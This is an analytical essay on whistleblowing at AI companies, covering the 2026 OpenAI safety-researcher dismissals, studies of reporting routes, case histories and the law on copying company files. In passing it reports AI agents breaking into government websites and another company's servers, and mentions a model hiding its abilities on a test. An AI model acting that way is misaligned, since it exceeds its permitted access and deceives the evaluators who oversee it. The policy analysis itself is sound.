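The White House wants outside checks at more companies. On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the first deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

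The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before those standards are due. They will also choose their own inspectors, as listed companies choose their financial auditors, but no law will back the arrangement. The auditors could still be valuable if employees can talk to them freely, which is why the dismissals at OpenAI that autumn were so important.

### The October 2026 dismissals

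The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures.

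A week later the three published a four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They denied giving The Information its story about Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end METR's work or to give outside auditors much less access. They urged the company to keep its advanced models easy to monitor and to honor its promise to let outside auditors work inside it. They also wrote that the abrupt dismissals and the company's statements about them were making former colleagues afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

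Each of them also posted a separate explanation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never finished the job.
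- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable, and the letter stated that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, as Chan reported.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. It praised the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas, and said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks. It described to Forlini a pattern of misconduct with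 several clear violations of its information policies, but did not connect the violations to METR or Hugging Face.

At that point OpenAI had not said what information the three had mishandled, who had received it or which rules they had broken. The reasons reported for Korbak and Wang come only from the two of them and concern quite different conduct, so these may be three separate cases.

Both sides' accounts could be true. Korbak may have told METR more than his instructions allowed because he thought an honest investigation required it. He would then see the disclosure as part of his job, even though OpenAI would consider it mishandling information.

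METR published its critical report on OpenAI's monitoring two weeks after the letter, so the dismissals did not prevent its publication. But the report described the monitoring system as of July 21, so it is weak evidence about how freely OpenAI's staff have talked to evaluators since October.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A similar dispute had arisen at OpenAI in April 2024, when The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner told his side in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz summarizes.

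By his account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and key methods well enough against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Later, a team went through all his communications. OpenAI then fired him over a brainstorming document he had sent to outside researchers about six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company could point only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027–28, a date it had already used publicly. It also accused him of being unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document. He says someone told him that the security memo was why he was fired and not just warned.

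He was about to receive shares worth nearly $1 million. OpenAI offered him the shares if he signed its exit papers, and he refused.

The company disputes the central claim, telling The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. No outsider has been able to check either account against the document and the messages.

Aschenbrenner is an awkward critic for defenders of confidentiality because he agreed with them about the danger. His memo asked OpenAI to guard its secrets better, and he took it to the board, one of the most standard internal channels a company has. By his account, OpenAI punished him for doing so, while OpenAI maintains that the memo was unrelated and that he shared a document he should have kept inside the company. Both he and Balesni reportedly removed sensitive details before sharing material, and in both cases OpenAI decided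 afterwards whether they had broken its rules.

### Who decides what counts as a breach

A company can't describe a leak in detail without repeating part of it, and it has good legal reasons not to discuss former employees in public, so OpenAI's vagueness is not evidence that it retaliated. If Wang had read an executive's email without a good reason, most employers would have fired her too.

But a company that was retaliating would probably have issued much the same statement, and current employees can't tell the difference any better than the public can. Suppose a METR researcher asks an OpenAI engineer whether the alarm in late June was the only one. The engineer knows of another, in a project outside the agreed scope of the study. Before October, he might have answered and told his manager afterwards. Now he has a good reason to say nothing until somebody approves the answer, and if nobody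 does, METR will publish a report without knowing it is incomplete. This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for firing Korbak, because the engineer doesn't know what they were.

No one knows how common this has become. The evidence for a chilling effect comes mostly from statements by three people who had just lost their jobs, although they were in a good position to hear from former colleagues.

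Internal trust can still work for ordinary problems, where managers want to know what is wrong and have no reason to punish the person who tells them. It is much less reliable when the report embarrasses the executives who decide what counts as a breach. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, but it also treats unauthorized disclosure as misconduct, and the company decides which disclosures are authorized. An employee can therefore talk to an evaluator believing they are protected from retaliation, and later discover that the company has treated the conversation as misconduct.

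Companies could fix much of this without giving up any secrets. They could put in writing what staff may tell an evaluator, so nobody has to guess during an interview. They could also let someone outside management, such as a retired judge bound by an NDA, review any dismissal over confidential information when the employee had recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator. The reviewer would see the evidence and publish only whether it supported the company's reason. An honest company would lose little by agreeing to this, and its employees would have a much better reason to believe its explanation. The auditors that six companies must hire by December 31 could review these dismissals if they report to someone other than the executives who made the decisions.

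## Which routes get failures fixed, and what they cost the insider

Each of the four camps can name a case where its preferred route worked. Supporters of official channels cite Theranos, a blood-testing company that lost its laboratory license after a former employee wrote to federal inspectors. Defenders of going public point to OpenAI's exit agreements. But a few examples don't show how often a route works or how much it usually harms the insider, and only a handful of researchers have tried to measure either.

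### Thirty famous whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases of whistleblowing between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They spent an hour and a half to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields.

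Half of the 30 made their first report inside the organization. By their last report, at least 25 had gone outside it, to a regulator, a reporter or someone else. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years in total. By comparison, OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning signs in May and the break-in at Hugging Face.

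Of the 30 whistleblowers, 17 to 20 suffered retaliation (the range reflects gaps in the public record). Six to nine of them lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 13 to 17 and helped those of five to nine. Erin Brockovich, one of those it helped, earned $2.5 million from a pollution case against a gas and electricity company and became a well-known campaigner.

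These figures are rough. Even a random sample of 30 whistleblowers would be consistent with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and this sample isn't random. It comes from a list of notable cases, which leaves out people who quietly persuaded a manager to fix something. Beri and Baker acknowledge that every case involved a successful tip and that famous cases are overrepresented. Government employees make up 43% of the sample, and three of the cases involve the NSA.

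A broader survey suggests that retaliation is less common than the famous cases imply. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, surveyed government staff in 2010. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats, roughly half the rate among the 30.

The most useful finding for designing a channel is that people were discouraged by fear of retaliation (at least 13 of the 30) and by doubt that anyone would act on their report (at least 12). The AWPA would help with the fear, but without an office to take reports, it would do little about the doubt.

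### Who catches corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined a larger sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and identified who first brought each one to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the SEC in 7%.

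Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The three economists also found that financial rewards encourage employees to come forward. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care, where they can claim a share of the money the government recovers if they expose fraud against it, compared with 14% in other industries.

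This finding supports the argument for protecting insiders of any kind, since they noticed more than the professionals did. It is less helpful for choosing a route, because an employee in this study could have gone to a regulator, a lawyer or a reporter, and most frauds that a company corrected after an internal complaint never entered the sample. Fraud is also easier to recognize than a dangerous AI model. False invoices are clear evidence that a company has broken a rule, but somebody who finds a model hiding its abilities may not even know whether the test was sound.

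*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, examines the internal reports that such studies miss. It draws on records of more than a million reports from a firm that runs hotlines for roughly a thousand listed American companies. Companies where staff use of the system was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference between companies, had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

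Defenders of confidentiality can fairly cite the hotline data as the best evidence that internal channels do some good. But companies with busy hotlines may simply be better run, and good management rather than the hotline may explain their results. Most hotline reports also concern workplace matters such as harassment, which a company has strong reason to address before someone sues. The data don't show how often staff persuade executives to delay a release.

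If AI companies ever publish statistics on safety reports, the study suggests that a lab that received two in a year should worry people more than one that received 200, although the lab with 200 would probably look worse in the newspapers.

### Government tips and retaliation claims

Supporters of official channels most often cite the SEC's whistleblower program. Beri and Baker note that it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But very few tips lead to awards. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

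That ratio, about one award for every 530 tips, makes the program look worse than it is. Two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips. An award also usually comes years after the tip and requires a large fine, so a report that led the SEC to order a small correction would not earn one. Still, someone has to read every tip, and critics whom Beri and Baker cite say only 30 to 50 people sort them. An AI office that received a thousand reports about misbehaving chatbots and one about stolen model weights would need staff who could quickly pick out the report about the weights.

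Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any fine, as the SEC does (10 to 30%), or more if the fines are small. They are small under current AI law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and offers no rewards. If it paid 30%, an informant could get at most $300,000 per violation, a little over half a year's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. That would help pay a lawyer but wouldn't make up for losing a career.

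An insider who suffers retaliation can take legal action, but the record is poor. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, analyzed the first three years of complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won only 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided and 6.5% of those that reached an administrative judge.

Those rates exclude settlements, which probably include some of the strongest claims, and Congress has since made the law more generous. Moberly also found that officials had read the law's protections narrowly, which fits the protests that Grassley and Leahy made in 2010. The rates therefore don't show that 96% of the complaints were bad. But the AWPA would send AI employees to the same department first, so an engineer with a legal right to her job may still not get it back.

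There is much less evidence about the staff of AI companies. AIWI's survey shows what some insiders fear but not how common those fears are. The companies could fill much of this gap by having an outside firm ask every employee whether they know where to report a safety concern and whether they think anyone would act on it. Until they do, the best evidence is what happened to particular people who tried each route.

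### Two reports to the government

Erika Cheung joined Theranos in 2013, soon after leaving college, and worked in its laboratory for about six months. She saw quality checks on the company's blood-testing machines fail repeatedly and staff discard inconvenient results as outliers. She told her managers, to no effect, and quit in the spring of 2014. Her colleague Tyler Shultz complained to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and anonymously to health officials in New York, but Theranos continued testing patients.

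In 2015 both spoke in confidence to John Carreyrou, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Theranos's lawyers sent Cheung a letter threatening to sue her. It was addressed to a place where she was staying temporarily, so she concluded that someone had been following her. That September she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that inspects medical laboratories.

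Inspectors arrived at the company's California laboratory the same month. In January 2016 the agency reported that problems there put patients in "immediate jeopardy," and in July it revoked the laboratory's license and banned Holmes from running any laboratory for two years. The company closed in 2018. In 2022 a jury that had heard Cheung testify convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Theranos lost its license about ten months after Cheung's letter, which is quick for a government agency. The Journal's first article appeared in October 2015, after the inspection had started, so it can't have caused the inspection. But the coverage that followed must have made it harder for the agency to impose only a light penalty. Shultz's complaint to New York the year before had not stopped the testing, and his family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers after Theranos identified him as a source.

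Cheung's letter worked because she sent it to an agency that had inspectors, detailed rules on how laboratories must check their machines, and the power to close laboratories that broke those rules. No American agency has all three for AI companies.

Thomas Drake's complaints about the NSA went to people with less independence. In 2002, three of his former colleagues and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, an expensive NSA program for sorting intercepted communications. They said the agency had rejected a cheaper system that better protected Americans' privacy. Drake, who still worked at the NSA, gave the investigators evidence.

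The inspector general's December 2004 report supported much of the complaint, but it was classified, and the public saw only a heavily redacted version, released in 2011. The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer after spending more than $1 billion on it, but the cost overruns were reason enough to cancel it, so it is unclear what the report contributed.

By then Drake had begun talking to a reporter at The Baltimore Sun. FBI agents searched his home in November 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. His lawyers argued that he had kept some of the documents in question for the inspector general's investigation. After the case collapsed, he received a year of probation and 240 hours of community service for a misdemeanor. The judge called the government's long delay in charging him "unconscionable." Drake had lost his career in intelligence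 and was working in an Apple store.

Prosecutors charged him over material connected with the newspaper, not for talking to the inspector general. He got into trouble only when he left the official channels, as their supporters could point out, but he left after those channels had taken two years to produce a report that nobody outside could read. The AI equivalent would be an agency that agreed with an engineer, told her nothing, and let the company release the model anyway.

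### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published an article about an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to write. It allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

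Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, before Reuters published its story. The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced an investigation. Forty-four attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. By the end of August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. In September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children.

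A reporter's questions got a result here faster than any official channel did in any of these cases. But this failure was unusually easy to expose. Readers needed no technical knowledge to understand the rule, almost nobody would defend it once they had read it, and Meta could delete the passages in an afternoon. Meta also had little room for denial, because the document was its own written policy.

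Deleting a rule does not prove that the chatbots behaved differently. To find out, someone has to test them or look at the company's records, and the FTC's order could help with that more than the article could.

Reuters did not say who supplied the document, so outsiders can't tell how the leak affected the source. Frances Haugen, who took a much larger collection of documents from the same company in 2021, identified herself. Anonymity is attractive to a source who wants to keep working in the industry, but it lasts only if the company fails to find them. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two of those, Chelsea Manning and the NSA contractor Reality Winner, lost it and went to prison.

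### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spoke out under his own name and used no documents. On September 8, 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

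The credibility of a warning without documents depends on who gives it and who backs it up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

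The companies responded first. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay within days calling on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On September 25, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. By then its agents had also got into government websites, so the pause may have had little to do with Coxon.

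Congress was quick to react and slow to act:

- **September 10.** Senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the next week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- **September 15.** Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their existing bill for a federal program to assess AI systems, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported. But Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing before a six-week recess, and President Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.
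- **September 29.** The Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill would appear before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- **September 30.** Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents and proposed making companies liable for the attacks they carry out. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for regulation put him at odds with much of his party.

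Republican senators also blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills by a fast-track procedure. One was from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who promised to keep trying (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Coxon's warning also reached the New York City Council, whose speaker asked him to testify on October 5 while members considered a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

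By December 1, twelve weeks after the resignation, Congress had passed none of the safety bills. The Democrats had won both chambers, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had heavily influenced their vote. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what the new majority would do. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

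It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Coxon. Solender ties the new activity in Congress to several current and former employees who spoke out that week, of whom Coxon was the best known. Hawley and Blumenthal's letter justified the vote by citing the incidents of agents breaking into public websites. Those incidents gave officials something specific to investigate, with logs they could subpoena, which a general charge that a company is gambling with people's lives does not. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC demanded documents about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic that month.

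Coxon probably made it easier for other people to act on what they already knew, but that effect depended on timing. The thirteen signers of the Right to Warn letter made a similar argument in 2024, before any lab had admitted that its models had broken into another company's servers. Congress has still not passed the whistleblower bill that followed the letter.

By resigning, Coxon also made sure that Anthropic could not fire him. Resigning might have much more serious consequences for an employee with a mortgage or a work visa.

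### Documents from a lawsuit

Some of the most revealing documents about OpenAI became public because of a dispute between two of its founders. Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and the company in federal court in August 2024, arguing that they had abandoned its original mission as a nonprofit. In a lawsuit like *Musk v. Altman*, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

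In October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. He testified that in 2023 he had written the board's independent members a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Much of his evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak.

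Sutskever had used the most powerful internal channel, the board, which could fire the chief executive and did so in November 2023. Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever left the company the following May and started his own. His account became public two years after the firing, too late to affect the outcome.

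The big advantage of litigation for the insider is that a witness who answers questions under oath is obeying a court, so an NDA is no excuse for silence and the company can't easily punish the answers. But an insider with a safety concern can't choose this route alone, because someone else must have a legal claim and the money to pursue it. That person will ask for whatever helps them win. Musk owned a rival AI company and was interested in OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, so if Sutskever had known about a hidden test result, Musk's lawyers might never have asked about it.

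The case does give employees another reason to put their warnings in writing, since a company can't hand over a conversation in a corridor.

### Cases that nobody sees

The table compares the five cases by speed and cost.

| Case | First response | Binding result | Cost to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos, complaint to a regulator | Inspection the same month | License revoked after about ten months | Threat of a lawsuit |
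| Drake, evidence to an inspector general | Secret report after about two years | None clearly due to the report | Lost career, and prosecution after he spoke to a reporter |
| Meta, document to Reuters | Passages deleted before publication | FTC order to supply information, within a month | Unknown |
| Coxon, public warning | Company pledges within days | No federal law after twelve weeks | Gave up his job |
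| *Musk v. Altman*, testimony under oath | None at the time of the testimony | None on safety | Little, since he had already left |

All five cases are in the table only because the public heard about them, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the table alone that an insider with a damning document should call a reporter.

Suppose 100 employees at AI companies each discover a serious failure and tell a manager. The managers quietly fix 40 of the failures. Of the other 60 employees, 45 give up, ten write confidentially to a regulator, and five call a reporter. The regulator gets five more failures fixed without announcing it. The reporters publish three of the five stories, and two of those lead to a fix.

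In this invented example, a researcher who works from newspapers will find only the three published stories. The internal warning failed in all three, and the press got the problem fixed in two, so internal channels seem to work 0% of the time and the press 67%. In fact, managers fixed 40% of the failures they heard about, while the regulator got 50% fixed and reporters 40%. Any study that relies on famous cases is biased in the same direction.

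Even the true rates could not be compared fairly, because the reporters in this example only heard about problems that a manager had already refused to fix. A route that gets 40% of these hard cases fixed may well be better than one that gets 40% of all cases fixed. To compare the routes properly, someone would have to send similar problems down each, which no company or regulator is likely to agree to.

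The public doesn't see successful confidential reports, because a regulator that promised secrecy can't publicize the result and a company that fixed a flaw before release has no incident to announce. If someone at OpenAI had persuaded the staff on call to stop the July test, there would have been no break-in or congressional letters to study.

Failed leaks also stay out of public view. An editor may decide that a document isn't newsworthy, or be unable to confirm that it is genuine, and the source may still lose their job if the company traces the leak. Because the public hears about neither the document nor the dismissal, leaking looks more effective and safer than it is. Internal reporting probably looks riskier than it is, because the people who complain publicly about retaliation are mostly those who suffered it.

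Much wrongdoing never surfaces by any route. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based this on the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. Those companies all had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to scrutinize the old accounts, so hidden frauds were more likely to emerge. Anthropic's review of its old test transcripts in July 2026 was a smaller case of old records getting a second look by chance.

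Better evidence would have to follow reports from the time insiders make them, before anyone knows the outcome. The yearly summaries that California's attorney general must publish under SB 53 are a good opportunity to provide this evidence. A count of reports alone would be of little use, so the summaries should also give the number that led a company to change something, how long the changes took, and how many of the people who made the reports still had their jobs a year later.

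## When taking company documents is protected and when it is theft

Insiders copy files because documents, such as the Meta chatbot rules that Reuters obtained, are harder for a company to deny than an insider's account. Even when the law protects someone for reporting a problem, they can still be sued or prosecuted for taking documents to prove it.

American whistleblower statutes mostly determine whether a company may punish an employee for reporting. But whether she may take files, and whom she may show them to, depends on trade-secret law, her contract, computer-crime laws and a few court decisions, most of them about banks, insurers and defense contractors.

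### The federal trade-secret immunity

The most useful protection is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which added an immunity for whistleblowers to the U.S. Code as section 1833(b) of Title 18. Nobody can be liable under federal or state trade-secret law, in a criminal or a civil case, for a disclosure that meets four conditions:

- It is "in confidence." Posting a file online fails this condition, even if an official receives a copy too.
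- It goes to a lawyer, or to a federal, state or local official. A state attorney general qualifies, and a lawyer can pass the file on. A journalist doesn't qualify, and neither does an outside evaluator such as METR or, on a plain reading, the EU's AI Office.
- Its purpose is "solely" to report or investigate a violation. An engineer who also hopes to impress a future employer is in trouble, and a company's lawyers will look hard for a second motive.
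- The violation is a "suspected violation of law." She doesn't have to be right, but there must be some law that she thinks the company has broken.

The immunity also covers disclosing a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. Someone who sues over retaliation can show the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if any filing that contains it is also under seal.

The fourth condition excludes dangers that are legal. The San Francisco researcher who expected an attack on hospitals had no violation to report, so the immunity would not cover her test results even if she sent them confidentially to a federal agency. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing some reports of lawful but catastrophic danger, but the federal immunity has no such provision. A safety researcher could therefore be protected for making a report but not for attaching company documents to it. Congress could fix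 this by extending the fourth condition to cover substantial and specific dangers.

The immunity has two other gaps. It applies only to trade-secret law, so a company can still sue for breach of an NDA or for misuse of its computers. It also covers disclosing a file but not how the person got it. The U.S. Code leaves people liable for "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means," so an engineer who logs in with a colleague's password can't rely on the immunity.

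Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement about confidential information, or refer in the agreement to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. A company that leaves out the notice can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret suit. The penalty is mild, but the notice requirement means many insiders could learn about the immunity from their own NDAs.

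### How judges weigh copied files

Where the immunity doesn't apply, judges usually ask whether the employee acted reasonably. The most influential list of factors comes from Judge Gilman (2008), in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co*, a case about an insurance claims adjuster who had joined a class action over unequal pay. Kathleen Niswander gave her lawyers confidential claim files, and the insurer fired her. The court considered six things:

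1. How she obtained the documents.
2. Whom she gave them to.
3. What they contained, including how confidential they were and how relevant to her claim.
4. Why she handed them over, for example in answer to a formal request in a lawsuit.
5. What the employer's privacy policy covered.
6. Whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander had the files at home for her work and gave them only to her lawyers, which helped her case a little. But she admitted the files did not support her pay claim. She had sent some of them, with policyholders' personal information, only to remind herself of times when she thought her supervisor had retaliated against her. The court thought she could have written notes instead, and it upheld her dismissal. She wasn't liable for taking the files, because a lower court had rejected the insurer's claim that she had wrongfully taken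 its property and the insurer did not appeal.

Gilman contrasted two earlier cases. In one, an employee who searched his supervisor's desk at night and showed a colleague what he found lost his protection. In the other, an employee came across evidence of age discrimination on a computer his employer had given him, passed it to his lawyer, and was allowed to take his case to trial. An AI engineer who finds an alarming test result in her own project folder is much more like the second employee.

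The New Jersey Supreme Court was more generous to the employee in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, thought the company had passed her over for promotion because she was a woman. She copied more than 1,800 pages that her job gave her access to, some with colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers, and gave them to her lawyer, according to the law firm Littler (2010). The company fired her after her lawyer questioned her supervisor under oath using another document she had copied, his performance review.

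The court expanded the *Niswander* factors to include the strength of the employee's reason for copying, the purpose of the discrimination laws, and the effect of a ruling on the balance between employers' and employees' rights. It reinstated the jury's verdict for Quinlan. But her victory depended on a fine distinction, because the jury could find that the company had fired her for *using* the review in her lawsuit and not for taking it. The court warned that "the risk of self-help is high" for employees who collect their own evidence.

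### Eleven gigabytes from General Dynamics

Both of those cases were about discrimination, and neither binds a federal court in California. The leading decision there is Judge Gould's in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at a company that made communications technology for the military. She suspected the company was hiding inventions the government had a right to use. After learning she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages.

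She chose the files by browsing through folder names, without opening any documents. If something looked relevant, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder." The files included messages between the company and its lawyers, other contractors' trade secrets, sensitive government information and at least one patent application under a government secrecy order. Within days of her departure, the company noticed and obtained a court order for the return of the files.

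Cafasso asked the court not to enforce her confidentiality agreement, arguing that she was exposing fraud on the government. The judges saw "some merit" in an exception of this kind but did not decide whether to adopt one. They wrote that anyone relying on it would have to show that taking the particular documents was reasonably necessary, and Cafasso had not tried to. They ruled against her on the contract and made her pay some of the company's legal fees.

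Her fraud claim also failed. Despite all those files, her complaint did not identify a single false claim for payment, and she refused to tell the company which documents supported her case.

The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud on the government. In *The False Claims Act Creates a “Zone of Protection” That Bars Suits* (2015), the law professor Joel Hesch argues that companies should not be able to sue employees who copy documents to report such fraud. His proposal would help an engineer whose company sold the Pentagon a model with faked test results, but most AI safety failures don't involve government money.

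### Charles Erhart's ten years in court

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank, suspected that the bank was breaking the law, including by giving the SEC a misleading answer to a subpoena. In March 2015, his supervisor walked out during an examination by the bank's regulator. Judge Bashant (2023) recounts in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* that Erhart contacted the regulator the next morning and spent the weekend writing up his findings in 10 to 15 pages. The bank fired him in June, and he sued the bank, which sued him in return.

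The bank sued Erhart over the files he had copied. He had access to confidential records as an auditor, according to the court's earlier order in *Erhart v BofI* (2017). He said he was afraid managers would delete or alter them. The law firm White and Williams reports that he sent his mother material that included a spreadsheet of customers' Social Security numbers, and downloaded bank documents on his girlfriend's computer. The bank also accused him of leaking to The New York Times.

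In 2017, Judge Bashant treated each recipient differently:

- **The government.** If the law lets an employee give documents to officials, she wrote, the employer can't then make him pay damages for doing so, as Courthouse News reported.
- **His mother and girlfriend.** Erhart said that his mother was keeping the files safe, and his girlfriend never looked at them. The judge let him make that argument at trial, where he would have to show that he had taken only what he needed, according to the law firm Proskauer.
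- **The newspaper.** She found no whistleblower protection for the alleged leak to the Times, according to Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures*.

In 2022, a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation and rejected all six of the bank's claims before it. These included breach of contract, wrongful taking of property and two kinds of computer misuse. None was a trade-secret claim, so the federal immunity alone would not have defeated any of them. Erhart had emailed customers' Social Security numbers to his mother, but the jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so the verdict doesn't establish that whistleblowers may do this.

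An appeals court upheld the award in February 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025) reported, almost ten years after Erhart first called the regulator. The award didn't include lost wages because he had failed to give the bank an estimate of them before the trial. The bank's chief executive had also sued him separately over personal information in the files. According to Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024), a jury in that case awarded the chief executive $1,502, which would barely pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time. An appeals court later found fault with the jury's instructions, but Erhart still had to fight the second lawsuit.

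### When copying becomes a crime

Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and meant or knew that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents, carries up to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million.

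Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

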